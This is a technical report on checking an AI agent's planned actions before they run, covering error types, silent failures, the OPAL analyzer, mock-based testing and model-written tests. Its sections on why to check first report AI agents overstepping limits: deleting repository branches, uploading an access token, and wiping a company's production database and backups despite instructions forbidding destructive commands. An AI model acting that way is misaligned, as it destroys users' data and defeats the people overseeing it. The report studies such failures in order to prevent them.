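# Checking an AI agent's planned actions before they run: analyzers, mock tests and critic models

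## How agents act through code, and what can go wrong

A language-model agent is software in which a language model decides what to do and other software does it. For example, an agent asked to put the films mentioned in a pile of articles into a database reads files, runs commands and changes records until it finishes or gives up. A mistake that would only produce wrong text in a chatbot can lead an agent to add wrong rows to the database or delete it entirely. Developers can therefore add a checker, a separate component that examines a planned action before it runs.

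### The loop and the code plan

The model in an agent cannot run anything by itself. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. This cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. In a sample session from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the agent is asked to fix failing tests. The model's first call runs the tests, and three fail. The model then reads the two files involved, edits one of them and runs the tests again.

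The planner is the model that makes these decisions and writes them down. Its request is only text until another program acts on it, so a checker can examine the request first.

Agents have typically called tools in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, or another fixed format. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed that the planner write Python instead, so that one action could combine several tools. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes code as the interface that turns a model's output into operations on real systems, and commercial products also let agents act through code. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. Making each call separately takes 20 round trips through the model, whereas one script can run all 20 lookups and return only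 the employees who overspent.

The drawback of this saving is that the intermediate results never reach the planner, so it has no chance to detect an odd one.

A plan in this form is called a code plan, and the software that runs it is called the interpreter. The example below is similar to, but simpler than, the programs in *TEXT2DB* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose agent updates databases with facts from documents.

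```python
titles = find_names(text, "movie")
rows = []
for title in titles:
    row = extract(text, title, ["Release Date", "Budget"])
    row["Title"] = title
    row["Genre"] = classify(text, ["Action", "Comedy", "Drama"])
    rows.append(row)
add_rows(rows, database, "movie")
```

The first line sends the text to an extraction model, which returns the film titles it finds. For each title, `extract` uses a model to get the release date and budget, and `classify` uses one to choose one of three genres. The program collects the answers in a list of rows. Only the last line, which writes the rows into the database's movie table, changes anything outside the program. Each tool has a contract, which is what its documentation says about its inputs, its outputs and when to use it. The contract for `extract`, for instance, requires a text, a name and a list of attributes.

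### Six ways to get it wrong

A Python program with a missing closing bracket has a syntax error. Syntax errors are the mildest kind of error because the interpreter rejects the program before running any of it and reports where the problem is.

A wrong argument type is nearly as easy to see. Suppose the planner writes `"Budget"` where the contract requires `["Budget"]`, giving text instead of a list with one item. Jiao and colleagues show a plan with this mistake. Many tools would stop with an error, but Python can step through text letter by letter, so a carelessly written tool might look for attributes called B, u and d.

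A planner can also choose the wrong tool. The movie table in the example holds genres from a fixed set, and `classify` picks from that set. If the planner uses `extract` for the genre instead, it may get back "superhero film", which is a good description but matches no genre in the table.

Wrong data flow means that the output of one call is used in the wrong place in another. One plan in *TEXT2DB* had to fill three linked tables, for films, actors and characters, from an article about a Captain America film. To record who played whom, the program needed each actor's ID number. It had stored those numbers under the actors' names but looked them up under the characters' names, such as Steve Rogers, which matched no actor. Because the planner had written the lookup so that a missing name would not crash the program, four characters went into the database without an actor.

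Databases also have rules about what they can store. A foreign key requires a value in one table to point to an existing row in another, so a character cannot belong to a film that is missing from the film table. Another common rule forbids duplicates. A plan can extract every fact correctly and still break one of these rules when it writes the facts to the database.

The sixth kind is an action beyond what the user asked for, which can be a problem even when the code itself is correct. The planner might notice that some older films lack a budget and add a line that deletes them. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to restructure a live database. The company attributes all three to overeagerness.

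Other papers classify tool-use errors differently. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates choosing an unsuitable tool from calling one that does not exist, and the ToolScan list, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces, also counts redundant and missing calls. The most useful scheme for designing a checker is probably the one in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), which sorts errors by where software can detect them. A simple comparison with the list of tools detects a nonexistent tool, an undeclared argument or a value of the wrong type, but it misses the error when the planner confuses two similar tools and the arguments fit both.

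The six errors above differ in what a checker must know to detect them. A checker can find a syntax error from the program text alone. To find a type error it also needs the contract, and to find a broken database rule it needs the structure of the database and often its contents. Detecting a wrong tool or a wrong data flow requires some grasp of what the data mean, for instance that Steve Rogers is a character. To detect an overreaching action, the checker must know what the user wanted.

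### Errors that raise no error

The six also differ in what happens if nobody checks for them. A syntax error always stops the program. A type error often stops it too, as does a broken database rule if the database enforces it. Programs with the other errors tend to run to the end and report success.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, sorts the outcomes of an action into success, clean failure and silent failure. In a clean failure, the action does not take effect and the agent finds out, as when a command uses an option that the installed version does not support. In a silent failure, the action has a wrong effect but raises no error. Althoubi's example is an agent that decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file whose contents have meanwhile shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the agent carries on.

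Outside services can fail in the same way. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial people-search service that expects a range of company sizes to be written with a comma, so 51 to 200 employees is "51,200". When the range was written as "51-200", the server dropped the filter, reported success and returned 160,884 records, exactly as many as with no size filter. With the comma, it returned 28,417. Such a large, plausible result gives no hint of the error, though an empty one might have. A check before execution could catch the hyphen only if the contract specified the comma.

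Usage of the term varies a little. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use it only for responses that carry a success status but do not answer the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) includes incomplete or ambiguous results if nobody tells the agent or the user about the limitation. The broader sense, a wrong effect without an error, covers bad reads as well as bad writes because a bad read can feed the next write.

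An agent usually corrects itself by running the program, reading the error message and revising the code. This works tolerably for clean failures, though it depends on how well the message explains the mistake. A silent failure produces no message to trigger a revision, so the planner treats the step as successful and builds the next one on it.

### Why check before running

For some actions, inspecting the result after the program has run is too late. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers depend on) and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that provides a platform for rental businesses to manage their work. The deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for a person to step in. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records a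 30-hour outage and significant data loss. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, and that its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

Most actions are far less harmful than this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates the harm of a coding agent's actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which anyone can reverse, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. When the possible harm is low, it is often easier to run the action and fix any damage than to check it first. The most harmful actions may be impossible to reverse, since restoring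 a backup does not retrieve leaked code.

Even a program that stops with a clear error can leave data partly updated. The Captain America plan wrote to the film table, then the actor table, then the character table. If it had crashed at the third step, the first two tables would already have changed, and a second run could have entered the same film twice.

A more everyday reason to check a plan before running it is to save time and money. If the text in the example program mentions 50 films, the program calls models 101 times before it reaches its last line, once to find the titles and twice for each film. If that last line contains a wrong table name, the user pays for all 101 calls, gets no result, and pays again after correcting the name. Jiao and colleagues built their checker partly to avoid such repeats, and placed it between the planner and the software that executes the plan. A checker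 can also test a plan with mocks, which are prepared answers used in place of the real models.

### What a checker can do

A checker receives the planned action and has three possible outputs:

- **Pass:** the action goes on to the interpreter unchanged.
- **Feedback:** the action does not run, and the planner receives a message about the problem so that it can revise.
- **Block:** the action does not run, and the matter ends there or goes to a person.

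OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes a check in front of a tool that can allow the call, skip it and return a message, or raise an error that halts the run. Its sample check searches the arguments for the characters that mark a secret key and, if it finds them, returns a request to remove secrets first. Anthropic's toolkit also sends the planner a message when the software denies a call, and the planner then typically tries a different approach. This is useful after a type error, but less clearly desirable after an attempt to delete a database, since the different approach may be another way of deleting it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a softer block for sensitive actions, in which the run pauses, a person approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from the same point.

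A checker can read the whole code plan before the first line runs, or it can examine each call as the running program reaches it. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling allows call-by-call checks because the program pauses at each tool call until the developer's software supplies the result. At that point the checker can see the actual values in the call, but earlier calls have already taken effect.

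This report uses three overlapping terms for checkers. An analyzer checks a code plan for syntax errors, logic errors and violated constraints, and returns feedback to the planner. A critic is a language model that judges another model's plan, action or work. A gate can block an action as well as comment on it. A critic whose verdict can stop an action is therefore also a gate, but a gate can be a few lines of ordinary software with no model.

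### Counting misses and false alarms

Althoubi points out that a checker that refuses every action is perfectly safe but useless, while one that admits every action prevents nothing. Describing where a real checker falls between these extremes takes two numbers. Suppose 10 of 100 planned actions are wrong or dangerous, and a checker flags 17 of the 100, meaning that it blocks each one or returns feedback on it.

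| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong or dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All actions | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the checker catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, 2 of 10, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Filling in such a table requires knowing which actions were actually wrong, which is hard when failures are silent. Althoubi addresses this by defining the correct effect of every test action before anything runs.

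Accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates, because a checker that passed all 100 actions would be right 90% of the time and still have a recall of zero.

The false-positive rate is also easy to misread. It is 10% in the table, yet 9 of the 17 flags are false alarms, because acceptable actions far outnumber wrong ones. As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. With 10 wrong actions among 1,000 and the same two rates, the checker would still catch 8 wrong actions, but it would also flag 99 acceptable ones.

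## The OPAL analyzer between planner and interpreter

Jiao and colleagues placed the checker between the planner and the interpreter in OPAL (Observe-Plan-Analyze Language Model), a system that updates an existing database with facts from documents. A user might keep a table of large earthquakes, supply an article about the 2019 earthquake in Peru, and ask OPAL to fill in the missing numbers of deaths and injuries. Other requests call for new rows, such as a flood missing from a list of floods, or a new column, such as the birth dates of heads of state.

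Jiao and colleagues first published the work in August 2024. OPAL ran on gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the design doesn't depend on the model, and neither do most of the limits on what its checks can detect.

### Observer, Planner and Analyzer

The Observer is a language model that summarizes the database for the other components. The larger databases in the benchmark average 297,000 rows, and putting a whole database in the prompt could distract the planner from its other instructions. So the Observer receives the table definitions and some existing rows, and returns a short description of each column with its meaning, format, possible values and a recommended tool. For example, it describes a film's budget as an integer in dollars and recommends attribute extraction. For the age rating, it lists the five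 labels from G to NC-17 and recommends classification.

The Observer also picks 20 existing entries as examples for the extraction tools. The word "location" could mean a country, a city or a district, but if the column already holds New York, Los Angeles and Boston, a tool given those examples is more likely to return a city. Finally, the Observer prepares data for the Analyzer's tests.

The Planner is the same GPT-4 model with a different prompt. It receives the user's instruction, the Observer's summary, the contracts of the tools and three example programs, one for each type of update. It returns a Python program, with any reasoning written as comments. The program can call these tools:

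| Tool | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | Text and a type, such as "movie" | List of names |
| Relation extraction | Text, an entity and a relation | List of related entities |
| Attribute extraction | Text, an entity and a list of attributes | A value for each attribute |
| Text classification | Text and a list of labels | One label |
| Entity linking | New entries and a table | The existing rows they match |
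| Normalization | New entries and a table | The entries in the table's format |
| Data infilling | New entries and a table | Database with missing values filled in |
| Row addition | New entries and a table | Database with new rows |
| Column addition | New entries, a table and column names | Database with new columns |

The paper mentions ten tools but lists only these nine. The four extraction tools and normalization use GPT models, while entity linking uses a separate model called GENRE.

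The paper gives two versions of the contract for relation extraction. Its table of tools specifies a single entity, as text, but the Planner's prompt specifies a list of entities. This may be a slip in the write-up, but in a running system, a checker based on the table would flag every plan that correctly followed the prompt.

The Analyzer receives the finished program and returns feedback in plain language. The Planner can then revise the program up to 10 times, and if the process fails, OPAL can start over at most twice. The paper doesn't specify whether each restart resets the revision limit. If it does, a single request could lead to 33 programs (three first drafts and 30 revisions). The paper also doesn't specify whether a program that still has errors after the last revision runs anyway, so it is unclear whether the Analyzer can block a program or only give feedback on it.

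### The three kinds of feedback

The first kind concerns syntax in both the Python code and the tool calls. An interpreter can already find errors such as a missing bracket, so for these the Analyzer only adds an explanation to the error message.

The paper's example of a faulty first draft comes from a request about a table of blizzards. In simplified form, the program was:

```python
attribute = "Country"
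names = find_names(text, "blizzard")
for name in names:
    row = extract(text, name, attribute)   # the contract requires a list: [attribute]
```

This is valid Python, so the interpreter accepts it, but a comparison with the contract reveals the mistake before anything runs. The paper classifies this mistake inconsistently, putting errors in tool calls under syntax but later listing a wrong argument type among runtime errors. The label matters little in practice as long as some check compares the arguments with the contract.

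The second kind of feedback covers runtime and logic errors. To find them, the Analyzer runs the program with mocks in place of the external models and compares the result with the Observer's data. A plan that relates two tables incorrectly could fail this test.

The third kind concerns database integrity. Jiao and colleagues wrote functions that check for duplicate entries and for broken dependencies between tables, such as a new film whose director ID isn't in the table of directors.

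It is less clear how much of the Analyzer is a language model. The paper prints the prompts for the Planner, the Observer and the tools, but not for the Analyzer. The integrity checks sound like ordinary software and the plain-language explanations like model output, but this is a guess.

The Captain America program, which entered four characters without their actors, shows how a bad update can satisfy an integrity check. In most databases, a foreign key forbids a reference to a row that doesn't exist but allows an empty reference, unless the designer separately disallows it. Because the four characters had empty references, a check for broken dependencies could have worked as intended and still passed the program.

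The same program has another flaw, which did no harm here because the article was about a single film. After processing the films, the program gives every character the last film's ID. If the article had covered two films, the program would have assigned the first film's characters to the second. This would not have broken any integrity rule, because every ID would still have pointed to a real film.

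The Analyzer's stated inputs do not include the user's instruction, although the test data are meant to imitate the request. The Analyzer therefore has little basis for detecting an action that the user never asked for. OPAL's choice of tools provides some protection, because they can fill in and add data but cannot delete it.

### The benchmark and the scores

To test OPAL, Jiao and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 requests for 203 databases. Of these, 195 use single tables from Wikipedia, with 116 rows on average. The other 45 use 12 larger databases, with about nine linked tables each, from the existing BIRD collection. Three doctoral students wrote the instructions, found suitable texts and made the correct updates by hand, and a second student reviewed each one. An average request requires 8.4 new values.

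The scoring is strict. A value counts as correct only if the table, the row, the column and the value itself all match the hand-made update exactly. A correct budget in the wrong film's row counts as wrong, and so does a correct date in the wrong format. Each request then gets an F1 score, which penalizes both wrong values and missing ones:

F1 = 2 × correct values / (values written + values required)

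If a request requires 8 values and the system writes 6, of which 4 are correct, the F1 is 8/14, or 57%. The reported score is the average over all requests, so a request for two values counts as much as one for thirty.

Jiao and colleagues compared full OPAL with a one-shot version, which uses the Planner's first program without revision. They also tried a fixed template that always extracts the names first and then every column with the same tool.

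| F1 (%) | Template | One-shot | Full OPAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data infilling | 7.23 | 16.25 | 38.85 |
| Row addition | 12.88 | 12.83 | 37.01 |
| Column addition | 0.00 | 7.04 | 26.34 |
| Wikipedia tables | 8.07 | 14.85 | 36.97 |
| BIRD databases | 0.00 | 0.04 | 21.74 |
| All requests | 6.73 | 12.08 | 34.11 |

The overall score nearly tripled, from 12.08 to 34.11. On the BIRD databases, the first draft almost never produced a correct value, whereas full OPAL reached 21.74. The gain was roughly 22 points for both simple and complex databases. For adding rows, the one-shot plans did no better than the template, so being able to write its own program gave the planner no advantage there until it could also revise that program.

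Even 34 is a low score for a system that writes to a database. The strict scoring may explain some of the shortfall, but few users would accept these updates without reviewing them.

### What the gap does not isolate

The 22-point difference between full OPAL and the one-shot version may not all come from the Analyzer, because full OPAL also gets many more attempts. A planner that could revise its program ten times using only the interpreter's error messages would probably also have beaten its own first draft. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of self-repair helps somewhat, and argue that the Analyzer gives better feedback at a lower cost. But they report no score for self-repair alone, which would be needed to test that argument.

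The one-shot version probably used the Observer, because the results table groups it with the template, which does. If it didn't, part of the gap comes from the Observer. OPAL without the Observer scored 21.59, only 9.5 points above the one-shot version. That smaller difference doesn't isolate the Analyzer's effect either, because removing the Observer also removes the data for the Analyzer's tests.

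The other rows of the table suggest that much of the score depends on extraction. Without the example entries for the extraction tools, OPAL's score fell from 34.11 to 23.50. When smaller specialized models replaced GPT as the extraction tools, it fell to 18.50. By contrast, removing only the simulated tests lowered the score by 1.4 points. The table has no result for removing only the syntax feedback or only the integrity checks, so it doesn't show what either contributes.

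The paper doesn't report how many faulty programs the Analyzer flagged, how many it passed, or how often it objected to a good one, so its recall and false-positive rate are unknown. The paper also gives no figures for time or money, although one reason for building the Analyzer was to save repeated model calls. Some of this could be recovered from the public repository from Jiao and colleagues, which includes the dataset, the code and saved outputs. The system stores successive versions of each program when it runs, so someone could count the revisions and check which of them improved the result.

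### Where the remaining failures came from

Jiao and colleagues also sorted 100 failed cases by the stage where the error arose. Extraction had the largest share and planning had 34%, which leaves less than a third for integration, the stage that fits the extracted values into the database. These failures come from the whole system, including the Analyzer, so the planning errors are ones that the Analyzer missed or the Planner failed to fix.

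Some of the planning errors were of kinds the Analyzer was built to catch. One was syntax errors, which the Planner could usually fix over several revisions, but not always when a database had more than three tables. Another was passing a tool the wrong type of argument, as in the blizzard program. Other planning errors were logic errors, such as choosing the wrong tool for film genres or ignoring a link between two tables. Planning errors were more frequent in requests for new rows, which often involve several tables.

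A perfect analyzer would have fixed at most about a third of these 100 cases, and perhaps fewer, since a corrected plan can still fail at extraction. Most extraction errors can't be found by reading the program. The tool may miss a fact in a long document or confuse related facts, such as a film's premiere and release dates. The Captain America article gives March 13 for the premiere and April 4 for the US release, and the program is the same whichever date the tool returns. The tool chose the right date here, but it also entered "USA" as the birthplace of all four actors, although the article doesn't say where they were born.

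A third type is a correct answer at the wrong level of detail, such as a country in a column of regions. The Observer's examples reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

The main difficulty at the integration stage was entity linking, which means finding the existing row that a new fact belongs to. In a large database, several rows may be plausible matches. Differences in format caused other failures. The normalization tool's prompt, as printed in the paper, contains an example that converts June 10, 2004 to 06-10-2024. If the running system used the same prompt, the tool was working from an incorrect example, and inspecting the Planner's program would not have revealed the error.

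### Later work on newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of OPAL with a newer planner. The closest evidence comes from a related task, building a database from documents instead of updating one. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 203 long documents in *Beyond Tables*. GPT-4o scored an overall F1 of 59.05, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.25, the highest of the models tested. These scores aren't comparable to OPAL's 34.11, because the task is different and the scoring accepts text that is 90% similar. But the gap between the two models suggests that extraction, the largest source of OPAL's failures, has become considerably more reliable.

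Links between tables are still harder for most models than the entities. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.93 on tables of entities such as companies but only 63.17 on the tables that connect them, even though Liang and colleagues gave it the correct entities for the second task. Models also broke rules that forbid certain combinations of facts. A better planner may therefore need less help with syntax but still need an integrity check.

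A small experiment in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) provides similar evidence. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write single database updates under rules that the database did not enforce, and both wrote updates that would have silently broken those rules. The finding also shows a limit of integrity checks like OPAL's, because a checker that reads the table definitions won't find a rule that only the database's users know.

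Other designs check the extracted data instead of the program. *DataMosaic* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts data, checks it against the database's rules, and repairs or re-extracts only the values that break them. In the paper's example, a company report gives opening cash as 18,524 in thousands of dollars, but the extraction model drops the "thousands". The closing balance is $32.368 million, so cash seems to have grown more than 1,700-fold in a year. A rule that cash can't grow tenfold in a year exposes the error, which a check of the code plan would have missed. The paper presents the system as a demonstration and reports no scores.

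*Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of count that is missing for OPAL. In its system, language models propose how a set of scientific data files should become linked tables, without writing any code, and ordinary software applies 39 types of check to each proposal before it creates any table. The team ran the system five times on each of four biomedical datasets, with Gemini models as the planners. Nine of the 20 first proposals failed at least one check. Automatic revision repaired eight of them, and a reviewer's one-line edit repaired the ninth.

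One of the nine would have done serious damage. The data came from seven groups of volunteers, and the numbering restarted at 1 in each group. The model proposed to identify people by number alone, which could have merged 151 people into 30 without an error message. The software rejected the proposal because the numbers weren't unique. It also rejected the model's first repair, which corrected the table of people but not the link to it from another table. The run took seven model calls instead of the usual four.

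Rankothge and colleagues report that their software caught every failure, counting as failures only the proposals that failed a check. They had no separate list of wrong proposals, so a proposal with an error that none of the 39 checks covers would have counted as a success. All five runs on each dataset ended with the same keys, which is reassuring, though the runs used the same models and could all have contained the same mistake.

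## Testing a plan with mocked model outputs

A program can follow every tool's contract, break no database rule and still attach a fact to the wrong row. OPAL's Analyzer checks for such errors by running the program on a practice case with a known answer. Mocks supply the facts in place of the extraction models.

### How a mock test works

Jiao and colleagues describe these tests in only a few sentences. The Observer generates one piece of mock data for the type of request, which may include values from several tables. The paper doesn't print a test, so the steps below are a reconstruction of how one would probably run:

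1. Take some rows that are already in the database as the expected result. For a request to add films, these could be one film with its actors and characters.
2. Copy the database, or a small part of it, and delete those rows from the copy.
3. Replace each extraction model with a mock that returns the matching values. When the program asks for film titles, the mock returns the title of the deleted film.
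4. Run the program on the copy.
5. Compare the copy with the original. A correct program will have restored the deleted rows.
6. Describe any difference to the Planner in plain language, for example "the new character has no actor ID".

The program's loops, lookups and writes actually run, so the test shows whether the program would behave correctly if the models' outputs were correct.

The mock's answers and the expected result come from the same database rows, so a factual error in those rows doesn't invalidate the test. In the paper's picture of the movie table, *Interstellar* has a gross of $165 million and a budget of $675 million, which look swapped. A test built on that row would give the program those figures and check its output against the same figures.

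The comparison should follow the links between rows and check, for instance, that a character's row still points to the right actor. A literal comparison of IDs would flag errors even when the program is correct, because the film program numbers each new row by adding one to the last ID in the table. A film that originally had ID 1 would therefore return with ID 508.

The mock should also check how the program calls it. In the blizzard program from the previous section, the planner passed `"Country"` where the contract required a list. A mock that ignores its arguments would still return the right country, and the program would pass. In the testing terminology summarized in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), a stub returns prepared answers, while a mock in the narrow sense also verifies how the program uses it. Jiao and colleagues don't specify which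 kind OPAL uses.

### The actor and the character

The Captain America program shows how much depends on the choice of test data. Its faulty part, in simplified form, was:

```python
actor_ids = {}
for name in find_names(text, "actor"):
    actor_ids[name] = next_actor_id()

for name in find_names(text, "characters"):
    row = extract(text, name, ["pay", "screentime"])
    row["ActorID"] = actor_ids.get(name)   # name is now a character
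```

In the last line, `get` returns an empty value when it finds no ID under the character's name.

Suppose the test uses the first film in the table, *Look Who's Talking*, with John Travolta as James and Kirstie Alley as Mollie. The mock returns the two actors and then the two characters. The program stores IDs for Travolta and Alley, searches for James and Mollie, and leaves both characters without an actor. In the original database both have one, so the comparison finds the bug. A mock with Chris Evans and Steve Rogers would expose it in the same way, but a mock with one name for both would not:

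| Actor in the mock | Character in the mock | Result of the lookup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Evans | Steve Rogers | Nothing | Test fails and exposes the bug |
| Person 1 | Person 1 | The actor's ID | Test passes and hides the bug |

The second row could occur if the Observer fills the test data with placeholders or happens to pick a film in which someone plays themselves.

The program never looks up who played whom, so changing a variable name is not enough to correct it. It needs an extra call to the relation extraction tool to find the actor who plays Steve Rogers. A mock prepared for the first draft may not include an answer to that call. The Analyzer would therefore need new mocks for each revision, or mocks that can look up any answer in the original rows.

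Only a practice case with at least two films would reveal the program's other flaw, giving every character the ID of the last film.

Jiao and colleagues print this program as their system's output, so the Analyzer appears to have missed the bug. They note that the model identified the tables as related but used the wrong key. They don't explain why the simulated test didn't prevent the error. The test data may have hidden the bug, the comparison may have skipped the actor column, or the Planner may have run out of revisions.

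### What the tests added to OPAL's score

To measure the value of the tests, Jiao and colleagues ran OPAL without them and left the rest of the system in place:

| F1 (%) | Full OPAL | Without simulated tests | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 240 requests | 34.11 | 32.72 | −1.39 |
| 195 requests on single tables | 36.97 | 36.90 | −0.07 |
| 45 requests on complex databases | 21.74 | 11.81 | −9.93 |
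| Data infilling | 38.85 | 38.93 | +0.08 |
| Row addition | 37.01 | 32.77 | −4.24 |
| Column addition | 26.34 | 26.30 | −0.04 |

Removing the tests made almost no difference on single tables, where a program has no links to get wrong. On the complex databases, it cut the score to a little over half. The whole loss was in requests to add rows, which often involve several tables. One would expect this pattern if the tests mainly catch errors like the one with the actors.

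The size of the effect is less certain because the scores without the tests are slightly inconsistent. Weighting the single-table score of 36.90 and the complex-database score of 11.81 by the number of requests gives an overall score of 32.20, not the reported 32.72. The scores by type of request do average to 32.72. If that figure and the single-table score are right, the score on complex databases must have been about 14.6, and the tests added 7 points there instead of 10. This fits another result in the same table, where OPAL without the entire Observer, and so without any test data, scored 14.74 on the complex databases. It would be odd for that version to beat one that lacked only the tests.

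Both figures also come from only 45 requests, so a drop of 7 to 10 points is equivalent to three to five requests going from a perfect score to zero. Jiao and colleagues give a single score for each setting, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary between runs.

### What a mock leaves out

A mock test cannot find extraction errors, the most common kind in OPAL, because it replaces the component that makes them. When the real tool entered "USA" as the birthplace of all four Captain America actors, the program was working as intended. A mock would have returned the birthplaces in the test data, and the program would have passed.

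Mocks also hide how extraction errors compound. Jiao and colleagues point out that some tools depend on the output of others, so an actor the first tool misses never reaches the second. A mock that always returns the complete cast doesn't test that case. It also doesn't test data formatting if it takes its values straight from the database. The movie table stores dates as 1989-10-12, but an article is more likely to have "October 12, 1989".

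A developer could cover some of this with deliberately bad mocks that return an empty list of films, a missing release date, or a date in the wrong format. These would show whether the program handles bad output, but not how often the real model produces it.

The more of a system the mocks replace, the less the test covers. If a test of the film program also mocked the function that adds rows, it would miss a duplicate film or a broken link between tables. Coding agents may be particularly prone to mocking too much. Hora and Robbes examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes to code) made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories that had set up coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

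That gap partly reflects which repositories use agents most. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors inside the same repository, the difference was negligible where agents had made 10 to 49 commits. Where agents had made 50 or more, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors, which they call a small effect. They counted mocks by searching for names that contain words such as "mock" or "fake", and did not measure whether the tests missed more bugs. The study is therefore a reason to check what an agent has mocked, but not evidence that agents' tests are worse.

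### When a model writes the expected result

OPAL can take its expected results from existing rows. Many plans have no such source, so a language model has to write both the test and its expected result.

Researchers first tried this on ordinary programming problems. CodeT, from 2022, had a model write many programs and many tests, and preferred programs that passed the same tests as other programs. AlphaCodium, from 2024, started with tests known to be correct, then added model-written ones. It kept the trusted tests as "anchors", so a repair that passed a new test also had to pass the old ones. Both designs account for possible errors in the model's tests.

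This is a serious possibility. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to write ten tests for each problem, then checked the expected outputs against a correct solution. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, GPT-4o got 89.8% of the outputs right. But one wrong output can spoil a set of tests, and GPT-4o got every output right for only 59.2% of the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 56.7%.

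These wrong tests led the models to break working programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt. After two rounds of revision in which it saw details of its failures on correct tests, it solved 97.6%. When it used tests it had written itself, its score fell to 87.2%.

This happens because false alarms are common when errors are rare. If nearly all programs are correct, a failed test is more likely to come from a bad test than from a bug. Chen and colleagues found this on both of their sets of basic problems. Results were more mixed on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems on which GPT-4o's first attempts were right only 46.0% of the time. Two rounds of simple pass-or-fail feedback from its own tests raised its score to 49.1%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score didn't improve. Current planners make fewer mistakes than these models did, so a larger share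 of their test failures will be false alarms unless their tests have improved as well.

Chen and colleagues also ran the program on a test input and showed the model the values of the variables at each stage, without an expected output or a verdict. On a stricter version of MBPP, another set of basic problems, this raised GPT-4o's score from 76.5% to 79.1%. Detailed feedback from the model's own tests had not changed the score. The gains were small and some models got slightly worse, but the approach could suit a code plan. A trace of the Captain America program would show IDs stored under actors' names and a search for Steve Rogers, which a capable planner should recognize as a mistake.

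A test can also fail to trigger the bug, as with the identical actor and character names. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a wrong expected output. To reduce wrong expected outputs, its method has the model predict each one eight times and uses the most common answer. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it's less likely to help if the model consistently misinterprets the request. For example, a model that interprets "release date" as the premiere may write a program that stores March 13 for the Captain America film and a test that expects March 13. The program would then pass the test even though the user wanted April 4.

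Merlin, a recent system for answering questions about large codebases, avoids part of this problem by requiring much less of its tests. In *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions*, Nazari, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to translate each question into a query in CodeQL, a language for searching code as if it were a database. Such a query resembles a code plan, except that it only reads. When a query fails silently, it typically finds nothing, which is also the result for a clean codebase.

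Before writing the query, the model writes short test code that the query should flag. In one example, the user wanted to find places where a Java program compared two arrays with the wrong method. The model's test code contained three such comparisons. An early query ran without error but found none of them, because it looked only for arrays of whole numbers. Merlin then had the model write a second, broader query that listed the types of the objects in each comparison. The list revealed the mistake, and the corrected query found all three.

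Nazari and colleagues tested Merlin on 182 questions and compared its answers with those of existing analysis tools. With documentation and compiler error messages but no tests, Merlin's queries found on average 31% of the locations those tools had reported. Adding both the tests and the diagnostic queries raised this to 62%. The number of questions for which the query returned nothing appears to have fallen from 92 to 32. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tests from that of the diagnostic queries.

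Merlin's test is also easy to pass. The system stops revising the query once it finds anything in the test code, so a query that flags far too much would pass. The model writes the test and the query in the same conversation, so a misreading of the user's question can affect both.

### Tracing a plan in text

A model can also trace a program in words, writing down what each line would do with a given input. This needs no mocks or scratch database. It might also catch errors of meaning, such as a plan that looks up Steve Rogers, a character, among the actors. But the model can make mistakes in the trace that an interpreter would not.

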